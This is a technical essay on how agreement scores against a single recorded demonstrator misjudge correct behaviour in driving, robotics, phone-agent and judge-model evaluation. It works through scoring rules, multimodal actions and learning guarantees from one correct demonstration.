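# Measuring agreement with a single demonstrator as a proxy for correct behaviour

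## Agreement scores and acceptable behaviour

Many evaluations of AI systems start from a recording of what a person did. The evaluator puts the system in the same situation and scores its output by how close it is to the recorded action. This person is the demonstrator, and any score that rises as the system's output gets closer to the demonstrator's is an agreement score. Evaluators usually want to know whether the system acted correctly, and they use the agreement score to measure this. It is a fair measure only to the extent that the demonstrator took the one correct action.

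The practice has grown up separately in several fields. In driving research the recording is a log. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo with 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, all from rare and difficult situations. A system gets images from eight cameras, the car's last four seconds of motion and a coarse instruction such as "go left", and predicts where the car should go. The dataset also holds the path the car really took over the next five seconds, and the usual score is the average distance between the two paths. (Some of the logged driving was autonomous, so the demonstrator here is sometimes another machine.)

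*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) measures this kind of agreement in robotics. It uses 225 demonstrations in which an operator steered a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The recordings contain camera images, the positions of six joints and the operator's commands, stored 30 times a second. Cowling kept 25 demonstrations out of training and ran each trained model on their frames. The action error is the average absolute difference between the model's commands and the operator's, (1/NHJ) Σ|â − a|, where â is the model's command, a is the operator's, N is the number of frames, H is the number of time steps ahead and J is the number of joints.

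For phone assistants, the recording shows a person completing a task. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, collected more than 16,000 tasks in 674 Chinese Android apps. Annotators described each task in words and then carried it out by opening, clicking, scrolling, typing and stopping. A model sees the recorded screens one at a time and names the next action. "Type match" measures only whether the model chose the same kind of action as the annotator. "Exact match" also requires the details to agree. A click must land inside the box around the element the annotator clicked, and typed text must be identical.

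The last example is a preference label. A rater reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, and a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) is marked correct when it gives the same verdict. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators each judged 120 pairs of answers, and the judge models' accuracy is their agreement with those 600 verdicts. Often there is only one verdict per item. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, has one participant per conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

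Agreement scores are appealing mostly because they take less work than letting the model act. Cowling notes that every trial on a real robot arm takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand. The study needed 930 trials, while scoring a finished model on the recordings took about three minutes of computing for one of its four model types. Replaying driving logs needs no simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) adds that letting the model drive and react has to happen in a simulator for safety reasons.

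Phone tasks show the trade-off most clearly. According to *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), people with no special training can add a task to a recorded dataset by performing it, and the same screenshots give the same test every time. To test an agent on live apps, someone has to write a success check for each task, often with knowledge of the app's internals. An app update can then break the check without anyone noticing, and advertisements, pop-ups and cached data change from run to run. Researchers therefore still compare agents' actions with recorded steps, as the offline tests in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) do.

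### Terms

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, by which a system picks an action in each situation. The acceptable set is all the actions or answers that would be correct in a given situation, and the acceptability score is the share of a policy's outputs that fall inside it. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) correspondingly defines error as the probability that an answer lies outside the set of correct ones. An outcome score measures only the result, such as a finished task or a passed test, regardless of how the policy reached it.

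Offline evaluation, which driving researchers call open-loop, scores outputs on recorded situations without letting the system act. In closed-loop evaluation, the system acts, and its actions determine what it faces next. All four examples above are offline. An acceptability score can also be offline if someone has worked out the acceptable set. An outcome score for a robot or a phone agent requires the system to act.

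A correct demonstration reveals one member of the acceptable set. A mathematician's proof certifies one correct answer, as Hanneke and colleagues put it, and leaves the others unknown. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) starts from the same situation, in which any correct answer is acceptable at test time but the training data show only one per question. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a score for phone and web agents as "partially verifiable" when it is based on one demonstrated action. A match is good evidence that the action was right, but the score does not distinguish a mistake from a different good action.

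### How the two scores are related

Take a large number of recorded situations and one output from the policy for each. Every output either matches the demonstrator's action or differs from it, and every output is either acceptable or not. Let

- V be the share of outputs that are acceptable,
- M the share that match the demonstrator,
- U the share that are acceptable but differ from the demonstrator's action (uncredited valid actions),
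- E the share that match a demonstration that was itself wrong.

The matches include some copies of wrong demonstrations, so the matches that are also acceptable make up M − E. The only other acceptable outputs are the uncredited ones, U. Adding the two gives

V = M + U − E.

This follows from the definitions and holds for any policy and any set of recordings, but it requires a yes-or-no criterion for matching. A click matches if it lands inside the box around the element. For driving paths or joint commands, the evaluator must first choose a tolerance, and M, U and E all depend on that choice.

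Yang and colleagues use the version without the last term because they assume that every demonstrated action is valid. The full version appears in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), where people mark a model's answers right or wrong and sometimes make mistakes. If the true accuracy is θ, and people accept a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, then the measured accuracy minus the true accuracy is α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ. The wrong answers that people accept correspond to E, and the right answers that they reject correspond to U.

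Suppose all the demonstrations are correct, so E = 0. Agent P matches the demonstrator 60% of the time and is wrong the other 40%. Agent Q matches the demonstrator 40% of the time, picks another valid action 55% of the time, and is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Matches (M) | Other valid action (U) | Wrong | Acceptable (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Agent Q | 40% | 55% | 5% | 95% |

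P scores 20 points higher than Q on agreement, but Q acts acceptably 35 points more often (95% of the time, against 60% for P). The gap widens over a whole task. If a task takes ten independent steps and one wrong step ruins it, Q finishes about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power) and P about 0.6%. These numbers are invented and deliberately extreme. Yang and colleagues give a similar example with three possible actions, in which the match rate doubles from 20% to 40% while success falls from 90% to 50%.

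M alone is not enough to detect this. When the demonstrations are correct, V can be anywhere from M to 100%. Comparing two systems by agreement is safe when U − E is about the same for both. That may be roughly true of two similar models with similar training. It is much less likely when one of them has had extra training on imitating the demonstrators, because such training can move a policy from one valid action to another, which raises M, lowers U by the same amount and leaves V unchanged.

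If some demonstrations are wrong, the agreement score is not even a lower bound on how often a policy is right. Suppose one in five demonstrations is wrong. A policy that copies every demonstration scores 100% on agreement but is right only 80% of the time. A policy that is always right can score at most 80%, and scores less if it ever chooses a valid action that differs from a correct demonstration.

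### Where the mismatch comes from

Agreement with a single demonstrator can differ from correct behaviour because several actions may be acceptable, the demonstrator may have made a mistake, people may differ, and the system may face situations that the demonstrator never did.

The most familiar case is probably one where several actions are acceptable. Im and colleagues give the example of booking a flight, where a user could tap the search button, type a destination into the search bar, or follow a shortcut for exploring trips. Their annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen across 4,173 phone screenshots. An agent that chose evenly among three valid actions would match the demonstrator a third of the time without ever being wrong. Driving has the same problem, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the penalty on valid alternatives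 among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Waymo addressed this by asking trained raters to score three different paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment in each scene. Xu and colleagues wanted those ratings to reflect the range of acceptable decisions, which a single logged path cannot do.

When the demonstrator makes a mistake, a policy that copies it gets credit and a policy that acts correctly gets none, so a wrong recording can add to both E and U. Yang and colleagues put the demonstrator error rate at about 20% in AndroidControl, a widely used set of recorded Android tasks, counting wrong action types and wrong screen coordinates. To clean a sample of 500 steps, they had a vision-language model check each recorded action against the written instruction for that step, and kept 398. The reliability of those discards depends on the model, but even half that error rate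 would be larger than many of the reported differences between systems on such benchmarks.

Differences between people are harder to fit into the identity. In MultiPref, a dataset of paired answers that Jha analysed, two screened experts rated every pair and disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some disagreement is mild. Among the annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the differing verdicts set a tie against a definite choice. But when five raters split three to two, no verdict can match more than three of them, so even the best possible judge gets 60% on that item. Two people who prefer different answers may also both be right by their own standards, and then V has no definite value until someone decides whose standard counts. This problem does not arise when judging whether a tap on a phone screen leads towards booking a flight, because the answer does not depend on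 who is asking.

All four terms of the identity are averages over recorded situations, so it does not cover situations the demonstrator never met. Qu and colleagues state that offline scoring assumes the model stays on the recorded path. If the model taps the wrong button, it still sees the screen the annotator reached next, so the mistake does not affect later screens. For the same reason, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop driving tests cannot measure how errors build up or whether a system recovers from them.

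Cowling found a clear case of this. The real arm's most common failure was never leaving its rest pose, which happened in 47% of trials for one of the models. No held-out demonstration could have revealed the problem, because the demonstrator always moved. Listing more acceptable actions for each recorded frame would not have helped much either, since nobody had recorded the situation in which the arm failed.

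### Predicting a person and acting well

These objections to agreement scores don't apply when the aim is to predict what someone will do. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of people using desktop software, meant for jobs such as testing interface designs. A simulated user that finds the fastest route to the goal doesn't show a designer where real users get lost. The researchers therefore measured how often the simulator's next action exactly matched the person's. It did so for 59.8% of 1,208 recorded actions, against 53.7% for an ordinary computer-use agent prompted to act like a user. *UserArena* (2026) similarly tests whether simulated shoppers make the same next decision as the real customer from the same point in a session. Agreement scores also suit programs that predict a human chess player's next move.

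In these tasks the only correct output is what the person did, so U and E are zero and V equals M. But the person might have acted differently on another day, so Chi and colleagues also compare the overall mix of actions. On a second benchmark, they divide the distance between simulator and human by the average distance between two humans. A value of one means that the simulator differs from people about as much as people differ from each other.

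The same recordings can be used to test either agents or user simulators. The 1,208 actions come from tasks released with *OpenCUA* (2025), a project to build agents that do computer work for people. Its developers marked several valid actions at each step by hand because they wanted to know whether an agent could do the job. For that purpose, a workable alternative is as good as the recorded action, but it counts as a miss for a user simulator, which is meant to reproduce what the person did.

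Preference labels are harder to classify because they can serve different purposes. A model meant to learn one customer's taste has to predict that person's choices, so what other people would have chosen hardly matters. A judge model is meant to find the better answer, though its developers may report the same statistic for it. Jha observes that how often a judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the developers hired.

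## How common scoring rules treat several good actions

When several actions are acceptable, people's choices may fall into separate clusters with little or nothing between them. The choices then form a multimodal action distribution, in which each cluster is a mode, or peak. The usual example is an obstacle in the middle of an empty path. Some people pass it on the left, others pass it on the right, and nobody goes straight ahead.

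In robotics, Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, noted that people faced with equivalent actions typically choose arbitrarily each time, since they have no reason to be consistent. This caused trouble for their method, in which a program asked its teacher for a demonstration whenever its confidence in an action fell below a threshold. Where the teacher sometimes went left and sometimes right, further demonstrations couldn't raise the program's confidence, so it would keep asking for more.

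In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) attribute variation in demonstrators' actions to personal style and to facts that influenced the demonstrator but are missing from the recording, as well as to arbitrary choice. They call a situation multimodal if the demonstrators' actions fall into two or more sets with a gap between every pair of sets. The gap matters because a compromise between two good actions can fall in it. For instance, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow in two different positions, but averaging the two sets of joint angles may give a position that misses that point.

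### Squared error and absolute error

Let −1 mean passing the obstacle on the left, +1 passing it on the right, and 0 driving into it. Half the demonstrators choose −1 and half choose +1. A policy that always steers to position a has an average squared error of

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

Driving straight into the obstacle scores 1, and always passing on the left scores 2. Lower is better, so the policy that crashes every time gets the best possible score for a fixed position. A second careful human, who picks a side at random, also scores 2, because the error is 0 when the two people pick the same side and 4 when they don't.

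This happens because the mean has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction, a standard result that Gneiting (2009) sets out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Here the mean is a position where nobody drove. Training with squared error leads to the same problem. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block around an obstacle to a target, and the 100 demonstrations were split evenly between left and right. A policy trained with squared error to copy them learned to push the block straight ahead.

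Averaging does harm only when the average action is a bad one, so an uneven split is less harmful. If 90% of people pass on the left, the mean is −0.8, which may well clear the obstacle. The ranking is still slightly wrong, since that policy scores 0.36 and always passing at −1 scores 0.40, but both policies are safe.

Absolute error neither favours nor penalises the crash. Every position from −1 to +1 has an average absolute error of 1, because moving towards one group means moving equally far from the other.

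| Policy | Squared error | Absolute error | Hits the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1 | 1 | always |
| Always left | 2 | 1 | never |
| Left or right at random | 2 | 1 | never |

Gneiting explains that any median minimises expected absolute error. With an even split, every point between the two groups is a median. If 51% of people pass an obstacle on the left and the rest pass on the right, always passing left has an expected error of 0.98, driving into the obstacle has 1, and always passing right has 1.02, so hitting the obstacle scores better than passing on the right. The average distance between two driving paths behaves similarly, as does the action error that Cowling measured on a robot arm.

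Gneiting objects to the practice of asking for a "best prediction" without defining "best" and then applying whatever error measure is customary. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean, while another always predicted 0.05. The uninformed forecaster did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but clearly worse on squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring rule in advance or asking for a specific feature of the distribution, such as its mean or median, and choosing a rule that suits that feature.

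That advice works for forecasts but not for acceptable actions, because the distribution of human choices doesn't determine which actions are acceptable. If the obstacle were a shallow puddle, half the drivers might still pass on each side, so the recordings and all the scores would be the same, even though driving straight through would be fine. Any formula that uses only the recorded choices would therefore give the same result for the puddle and the obstacle.

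### Exact match and human agreement

Exact match correctly scores driving into the obstacle below going around it. Driving into it matches no demonstrator, while any policy that always passes on one side or the other matches half the time. But exact match ranks good policies poorly against each other.

Suppose three actions are acceptable in some situation, and people choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A policy's expected match rate is the sum, over the three actions, of the probability that the policy chooses the action times the probability that a human does. A second human therefore scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38%. A policy that always takes the most common action scores 50%, and one that always takes the least common scores 20%, even though the second human and both policies always choose an acceptable action. Over ten such steps with independent choices, the second human would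 match the demonstrator's whole recording about 0.006% of the time.

The best strategy under exact match is always to choose the most popular action. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the same property for probability forecasts, where the "zero-one score" gives credit only when the outcome the forecast rated most probable happens. Tuning a system for exact match will push it towards the most common action, even if the alternatives are just as good.

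Evaluators often report how well two people agree with each other, as a reference level for the system. A system can exceed this level, as the example shows (50% against 38%), though many evaluators treat it as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulated annotators who sorted items into two classes. Each annotator labelled an item positive at random, with a probability set for that item. On new items, a model trained on 1,000 of these labels had an average agreement with the annotators of 0.67 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves.

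The model did better because it always gave the more probable label, whereas the annotators sometimes drew the less probable one. Richie and colleagues found the same result in many variants, including some where the two annotators had different thresholds. The result did not hold when the model lacked too much of the information the annotators used. Richie and colleagues also point to 20 real systems, in six earlier papers, that agreed with annotators more than annotators agreed with each other.

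Human agreement is useful for measuring how much people's choices vary, but it is weak evidence of correctness. If two people each independently pick option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, they agree on 82% of items. That figure is the same whether both options are fine and neither person is ever wrong, or B is a mistake and each is wrong 10% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that one can observe the agreement between two annotators but not their accuracy against the true label.

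A policy can match the demonstrator as often as a second human does and still make many more mistakes. In the three-action example, a policy that chooses the most common action 76% of the time and a wrong action the other 24% matches the demonstrator 38% of the time (0.76 × 0.5), the same rate as a second human who never makes a mistake.

### Log-likelihood

If a policy gives a probability for every possible action, the evaluator can average the logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. This is the log-likelihood, and higher is better. According to Gneiting and Raftery, it is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution gets the highest expected score. In the three-action example, a policy that copies the human proportions scores about −1.03 with natural logarithms. A policy that takes the most common action 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between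 the other two scores about −1.55. A policy that always takes the most common action scores minus infinity if the data contain any other action, because it gave that action a probability of zero.

So the rule penalises a policy for being consistent, even when it is consistently right. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* contrasts this with what a user needs, using the example of a mathematics olympiad, where one complete solution is enough for a medal and contestants don't have to reproduce the mix of solutions that other people would write.

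Human errors make the problem worse. If 49% of drivers pass the obstacle on the left, 49% pass on the right and 2% clip it, the best possible policy under log-likelihood does the same. It clips the obstacle once in 50 attempts and scores about −0.78. A policy that clips it once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise picks a side at random, is 200 times safer but ranks lower, with a score of 0.98 × ln(0.49995) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001), or about −0.86. Each further tenfold cut in its collision rate lowers its score by about another 0.05, and a policy that never clips the obstacle scores minus infinity.

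A road planner who wants to predict how often drivers will clip the obstacle does need the 2%.

Log-likelihood also gives no credit for coming close to the recorded action, since it uses only the probability of that exact action. Gneiting and Raftery discuss alternatives that take distance into account. One is the continuous ranked probability score. In the version where lower is better, it is the average distance from the policy's random draws to the recorded action, minus half the average distance between two of the policy's draws. For the original obstacle with no human errors, a policy that picks a side at random scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. Always passing on the left and driving into the obstacle both score 1. The score therefore favours a policy with the right spread, but it rates a safe policy without that spread no better than one that crashes.

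### Best of k guesses

Programs that forecast where other road users will go usually give several guesses. In benchmarks, they typically predict six paths per road user (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). A common score, the minimum final displacement error, is the distance from the real endpoint to the closest predicted endpoint, so the other five guesses don't affect it.

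This solves the averaging problem. With two guesses, one on each side of the obstacle, the error is always 0. Two guesses on the left give an average error of 1, as do two guesses straight into the obstacle. Covering both sides is therefore the best strategy. This suits forecasting, because a car approaching a cyclist has to allow for the cyclist going either way.

Adding a third guess at 0 leaves the error at zero, so the rule does not penalise predicting a collision. *Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks* (2017), which used this kind of rule for training, stated that the other guesses need not be correct. But a car can drive only one path. If a planner proposes left, right and straight on, its best-of-three score is perfect whichever one it then drives.

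Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, found that when there are many guesses, the best distribution to draw them from is approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to add up to one. In a numerical check with points drawn from a bell curve and 256 guesses at a time, the square root gave the lowest error. This distribution puts too much weight on unlikely paths. If two regions of equal width have true probabilities of 99% and 1%, taking square roots raises the rare region's share to about 9%. This happens because an extra guess where people are already likely to be reduces the error only slightly, while a guess in a neglected region occasionally prevents a very large error.

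One of two common ways to make extra guesses count is to report the average error over all the guesses as well as the minimum. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) does this with 20 guesses, on the grounds that users have little information for picking the best one. In the obstacle example, however, the average produces the same tie as before, because one guess on each side of the obstacle has an average error of 1, and so do two guesses straight into it.

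Waymo's motion-prediction benchmark instead requires a confidence with each guess. A guess counts as a hit if it ends inside a window around the real endpoint. Otherwise it counts as a false positive, which can lower the score depending on its confidence. A guess straight into the obstacle can therefore lower the score, but so can a good guess to the left when the person went right, because both count as false positives.

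Knoche and colleagues point out that minimum displacement error encourages several guesses close together in the most likely area, while the window-based score encourages guesses that are far apart. They therefore train one model to predict the whole distribution, then choose its six guesses to suit each score. The same model can do well on both, which suggests that part of the difference between systems on these benchmarks has come from how they select guesses.

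### Policies that can represent several peaks

Researchers have developed many policies that avoid averaging during training. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) lists several older approaches, such as dividing the range of actions into bins, fitting a mixture of bell curves, and learning a function that rates each candidate action. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) compares a policy of this general kind with one trained on squared error. When the demonstrated actions cluster on both sides of zero, the squared-error policy outputs zero, while the other policy keeps both clusters.

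Diffusion policies are now popular in robotics. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) describes how such a policy starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an action, or a short sequence of actions, remains. Flow policies instead move the random starting point along a learned field of directions. With both, the final action depends on the situation and the starting noise, so some starting points can lead to the left of the obstacle and others to the right.

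This works only if the policy changes its output sharply between the two groups of starting points. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth mapping from noise to actions can't give substantial probability to many widely separated peaks, because some noise leads to actions that fall between the peaks. They tested this in four simulated navigation tasks. A policy that gave one fixed answer failed every attempt at all four, because it followed the average path. A flow policy succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts on two tasks, but in only 41% and 47% on the two with 16 valid routes, even though it covered nearly all the routes.

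Suppose a perfectly trained diffusion policy passes the obstacle on each side half the time. Compared with one recorded action, it has a squared error of 2 on average, an absolute error of 1 and an exact match rate of 50%. Always passing left gets the same scores, and driving into the obstacle gets half the squared error. An engineer could reduce the policy's squared error by drawing many actions from it and using their average, but this would steer the car into the obstacle. The policy has learned from varied demonstrations, but the evaluator still compares its action with only one of them.

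### How often this happens

These calculations all assume a set of acceptable actions and a mix of human choices. They show how a scoring rule treats such a situation, but not how common such situations are in a real dataset. If one recorded frame in a hundred resembles the obstacle case, the lower squared error for crashing there changes the average by only 0.01. Differences between two policies in the other 99 frames could easily outweigh that.

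Some datasets seem to contain few such frames. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of peaks by grouping recordings of similar situations and looking for clusters in the actions that followed. Their estimates averaged between 1.0 and 1.23 across five standard collections of simulated robot tasks, even though researchers had used those tasks to test policies designed for several peaks. For a tissue-grasping task the team had designed to have two valid methods, the estimate was about 2.3 over 30 time steps and 1.5 over ten. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, likewise concluded from 28 robot benchmarks that the ability to represent several peaks doesn't explain the success of diffusion-style policies.

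*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) found something similar on real roads. On three sections where the car could mistakenly take a side road, a policy that output a single averaged action swerved towards it in 89% of runs, counting slight swerves as half. For a policy that could represent several peaks in the distribution of actions, the figure was 33%. Yet policies of the second kind needed no fewer human interventions overall, which the researchers attributed to how little of the route required representing several peaks.

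Counting peaks in human behaviour can't reveal good actions that nobody took. If every demonstrator passes the obstacle on the left out of habit, the data have one peak, and a policy that passes just as safely on the right gets a squared error of 4 and an exact-match score of zero. To find such cases, someone has to check actions that aren't in the recording, as Im and colleagues' annotators did for phone screens.

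## What can be proved from one correct demonstration

Recordings that show one good action per situation can still support guarantees about a policy, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about what the recordings leave out.

### From matched steps to finished tasks

Developers who compute a match rate usually want to know how often the agent would finish whole tasks. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound that connects the two. They treat a match as a guarantee that the action was valid, and a mismatch as inconclusive. The bound is

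J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − U).

J is the probability that the agent completes a task within H steps. M and U are the shares of matches and of uncredited valid actions, as before, so 1 − M − U is the share of invalid actions on recorded screens. C measures how much the screens the agent reaches differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest ratio, across all screens and steps, between the probability that the agent is on a given screen at a given step and that screen's share of the recordings. If 6% of the agent's runs are on a pop-up at step five, and that pop-up makes up 2% of the recordings, C is at least 3.

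To prove the bound, Yang and colleagues assume that a task fails only if the agent took at least one invalid action. The probability of failure is then at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the H steps. On recorded screens, the probability of an invalid action averages 1 − M − U. No screen is more than C times as common among the screens the agent visits as in the recordings, so the average on visited screens is at most C · (1 − M − U). Over H steps, the probability of failure is therefore at most H · C · (1 − M − U).

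On a ten-step task with C = 1, two agents can have the same 60% match rate but different guaranteed success rates. If an agent picks another valid action 38% of the time, 2% of its actions are invalid, and the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 80%. If it picks another valid action 30% of the time, 10% of its actions are invalid, and the guaranteed success rate is zero.

An agent can still complete tasks when its guaranteed success rate is zero. If mistakes at different steps were independent, an agent with 10% invalid actions would finish about 35% of ten-step tasks (0.9 to the tenth power). In the worst case, no run contains two mistakes, so the ten 10% risks add up to one failure in every run. Longer tasks need a higher share of valid actions to keep the bound above zero. Yang and colleagues allow 20 steps per task in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs apps on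 emulated phones, so the bound there is above zero only if more than 95% of actions are valid, even when C = 1.

A C of 1 is optimistic, because C equals 1 only if the agent faces the recorded mix of screens at every step, and real tasks start on one screen and end on another. If each of ten steps had its own screens, even the demonstrator would have a C of 10. This part of the penalty is an artefact of treating the steps separately, and a proof that compared the agent's average over all ten steps with the recordings would avoid it. The rest of C reflects a real problem. The agent's mistakes take it to screens that are rare in the recordings, and if it can reach a screen that is missing from the recordings, the theorem doesn't apply.

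The theorem also assumes that every demonstrated action is valid. If some are wrong, the share of invalid actions rises by E, the share of outputs that match a wrong demonstration. In the example with U = 38%, an E of 5% raises the invalid share from 2% to 7% and cuts the guarantee from 80% to 30%. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the demonstrations in AndroidControl are wrong, so an E of 5% is plausible.

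They propose to limit C and U by penalising the agent, during training, for moving away from a reference policy, such as the policy it had after imitating the demonstrations. They prove an upper limit on each, but neither limit is much use for interpreting a score. The limit on U is never lower than 1 − M, which anyone can work out from the match rate. The limit on C grows as the rarest recorded screen gets rarer, so it is very loose for a varied dataset. The penalty may still help in practice, since offline scores tracked task success more closely in the training runs that used it.

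### Simple demonstrators and simple rules

Yang and colleagues' bound applies to a given agent. A separate problem is whether a learner can find a good policy when each training question comes with one correct answer. Generalizing to new questions requires an assumption, usually that the demonstrator follows one policy from a known, limited list. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* instead assumes that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a limited list, and lets the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. For mathematics problems, this requires a model of what makes a solution correct, but not of how particular students write their solutions.

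If the demonstrator is always right, assuming a simple rule is weaker than assuming a simple demonstrator. One can turn any list of demonstrators into an equally long list of rules by, for each demonstrator, counting an answer as correct if they would ever give it. The reverse doesn't work, because a single rule that allows two answers to every question is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who can mix the two answers in any proportion on each question.

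The choice matters for maximum likelihood, the standard way of training language models on demonstrations, which selects the policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. It works well when the demonstrator is simple, but it can fail when only the rule is simple. The paper's example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rules. The strict rule allows only 0, and the lenient rule allows both answers. Suppose the strict rule is true, so every demonstration is a 0. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others gives the training data a probability of 1, and so does a policy that always answers 0. The lenient rule allows both policies, so maximum likelihood may select either. If new questions rarely repeat the training questions, the first policy will answer almost all of them incorrectly.

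The paper proves that maximum likelihood can fail even without such odd policies, when every policy considered chooses evenly among all the answers a rule allows and a single question is asked over and over. Suppose the true rule allows 101 answers, a false rule allows 100, and they share only one, which the demonstrator always gives. The policy based on the false rule gives that answer with probability 1/100, and the policy based on the true rule gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, however many demonstrations there are, and its policy is right 1% of the time, while the other would have been right every time. Exact match on fresh recordings also ranks the false rule's policy higher, at 1% against 0.99%.

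The paper's own method keeps a weight for every rule on the list, starting at 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rules that allow each possible answer and gives the answer with the largest total. It then sees the demonstrator's answer and updates each rule's weight:

- If the rule doesn't allow the demonstrator's answer, its weight drops to 0.
- If the rule allows both the demonstrator's answer and the learner's, its weight stays the same.
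- If the rule allows the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, its weight doubles.

Given a list of N rules and correct demonstrations, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were right. It chooses the answer with the most weight, so the rules whose weights double had no more combined weight than the rules whose weights drop to 0. The total weight therefore never rises. The true rule's weight never drops to 0, and it doubles every time the learner is wrong. After k mistakes, this weight is at least 2ᵏ, which can't exceed the starting total of N.

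With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions follow. Without the doubling, if it only deletes rules and follows the majority of those left, it makes at least 511 mistakes on at least one list of 1,024 rules.

This learner answers correctly in both of the cases where maximum likelihood fails. In one, the strict and lenient rules both allow 0, so it always answers 0. In the case with 101 answers, both rules allow the shared answer, so it always gives that one. It doesn't estimate how often the demonstrator gives each answer, which is sometimes impossible. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, a learner is always right even without data, but it can't learn from any amount of data which answer the demonstrator would give to a question that hasn't come up.

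For questions drawn at random, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to (log N)/ε. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner aims only to do nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the number needed may grow in proportion to (log N)/ε². So far this shows only what is possible in principle, because the straightforward version of the method stores a weight for every rule, and a model with just 100 on-off settings would have 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

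### What a demonstrator can hide

With a finite list of rules, enough correct demonstrations will always do. Hanneke and colleagues allow infinitely many rules, but at most ℓ correct answers per question, and ask when a learner can reach any target error with a finite number of examples. They compare three kinds of training data:

- the full set of correct answers to each question
- a right-or-wrong verdict on one answer that the learner proposes
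- one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator.

If the number of possible answers is finite, right-or-wrong verdicts are enough for exactly the same problems as full sets, although the known methods need more verdicts than sets. Demonstrations are not always enough, even with three possible answers. In the paper's example, most of the rules allow answer 1 and either 2 or 3 to every question, with no pattern to whether it is 2 or 3. One other rule allows only 2 and 3 to every question.

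A learner that sees one full set of correct answers can answer 1 from then on if the set contains 1, and 2 otherwise. Being told once whether 1 is correct is just as informative. But if the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner sees an irregular sequence of 2s and 3s. However long that sequence is, it could come from a rule where 1 is always right or from the rule where 1 is always wrong.

Suppose the learner answers 1 to a new question with probability p and otherwise guesses between 2 and 3. If 1 is never correct, its error is p. If 1 is always correct, its error is (1 − p)/2, because half of its other guesses are wrong. The worst-case error is lowest at p = 1/3, where the error is one third in both cases.

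Hanneke and colleagues prove that demonstrations are enough if and only if full sets would be enough for a harder problem, in which the learner must find an answer that is correct under up to ℓ + 1 rules at once. The harder problem matters because a demonstrator can choose to give only answers that several rules share, and then the learner can't tell those rules apart. In the three-answer example, the rule that never allows 1 shares exactly one answer per question with each of the others. That answer is 2 or 3 with no pattern, so nobody could predict it for a new question.

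Even when demonstrations are enough, a learner may need far more of them than full sets of correct answers. The number of full sets needed to reach error ε grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of demonstrations can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers to a question. If ℓ is two, cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many full sets.

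For ℓ = 2, the construction behind this result uses a square grid, say 100 by 100, in which each cell is a question with possible answers 1 and 2. In each cell, a coin toss picks one answer to be correct. The other answer is also correct, unless it is a 1 in one secret column or a 2 in one secret row. The demonstrator always gives the answer picked by the coin, so the demonstrations contain no information about the secret row and column.

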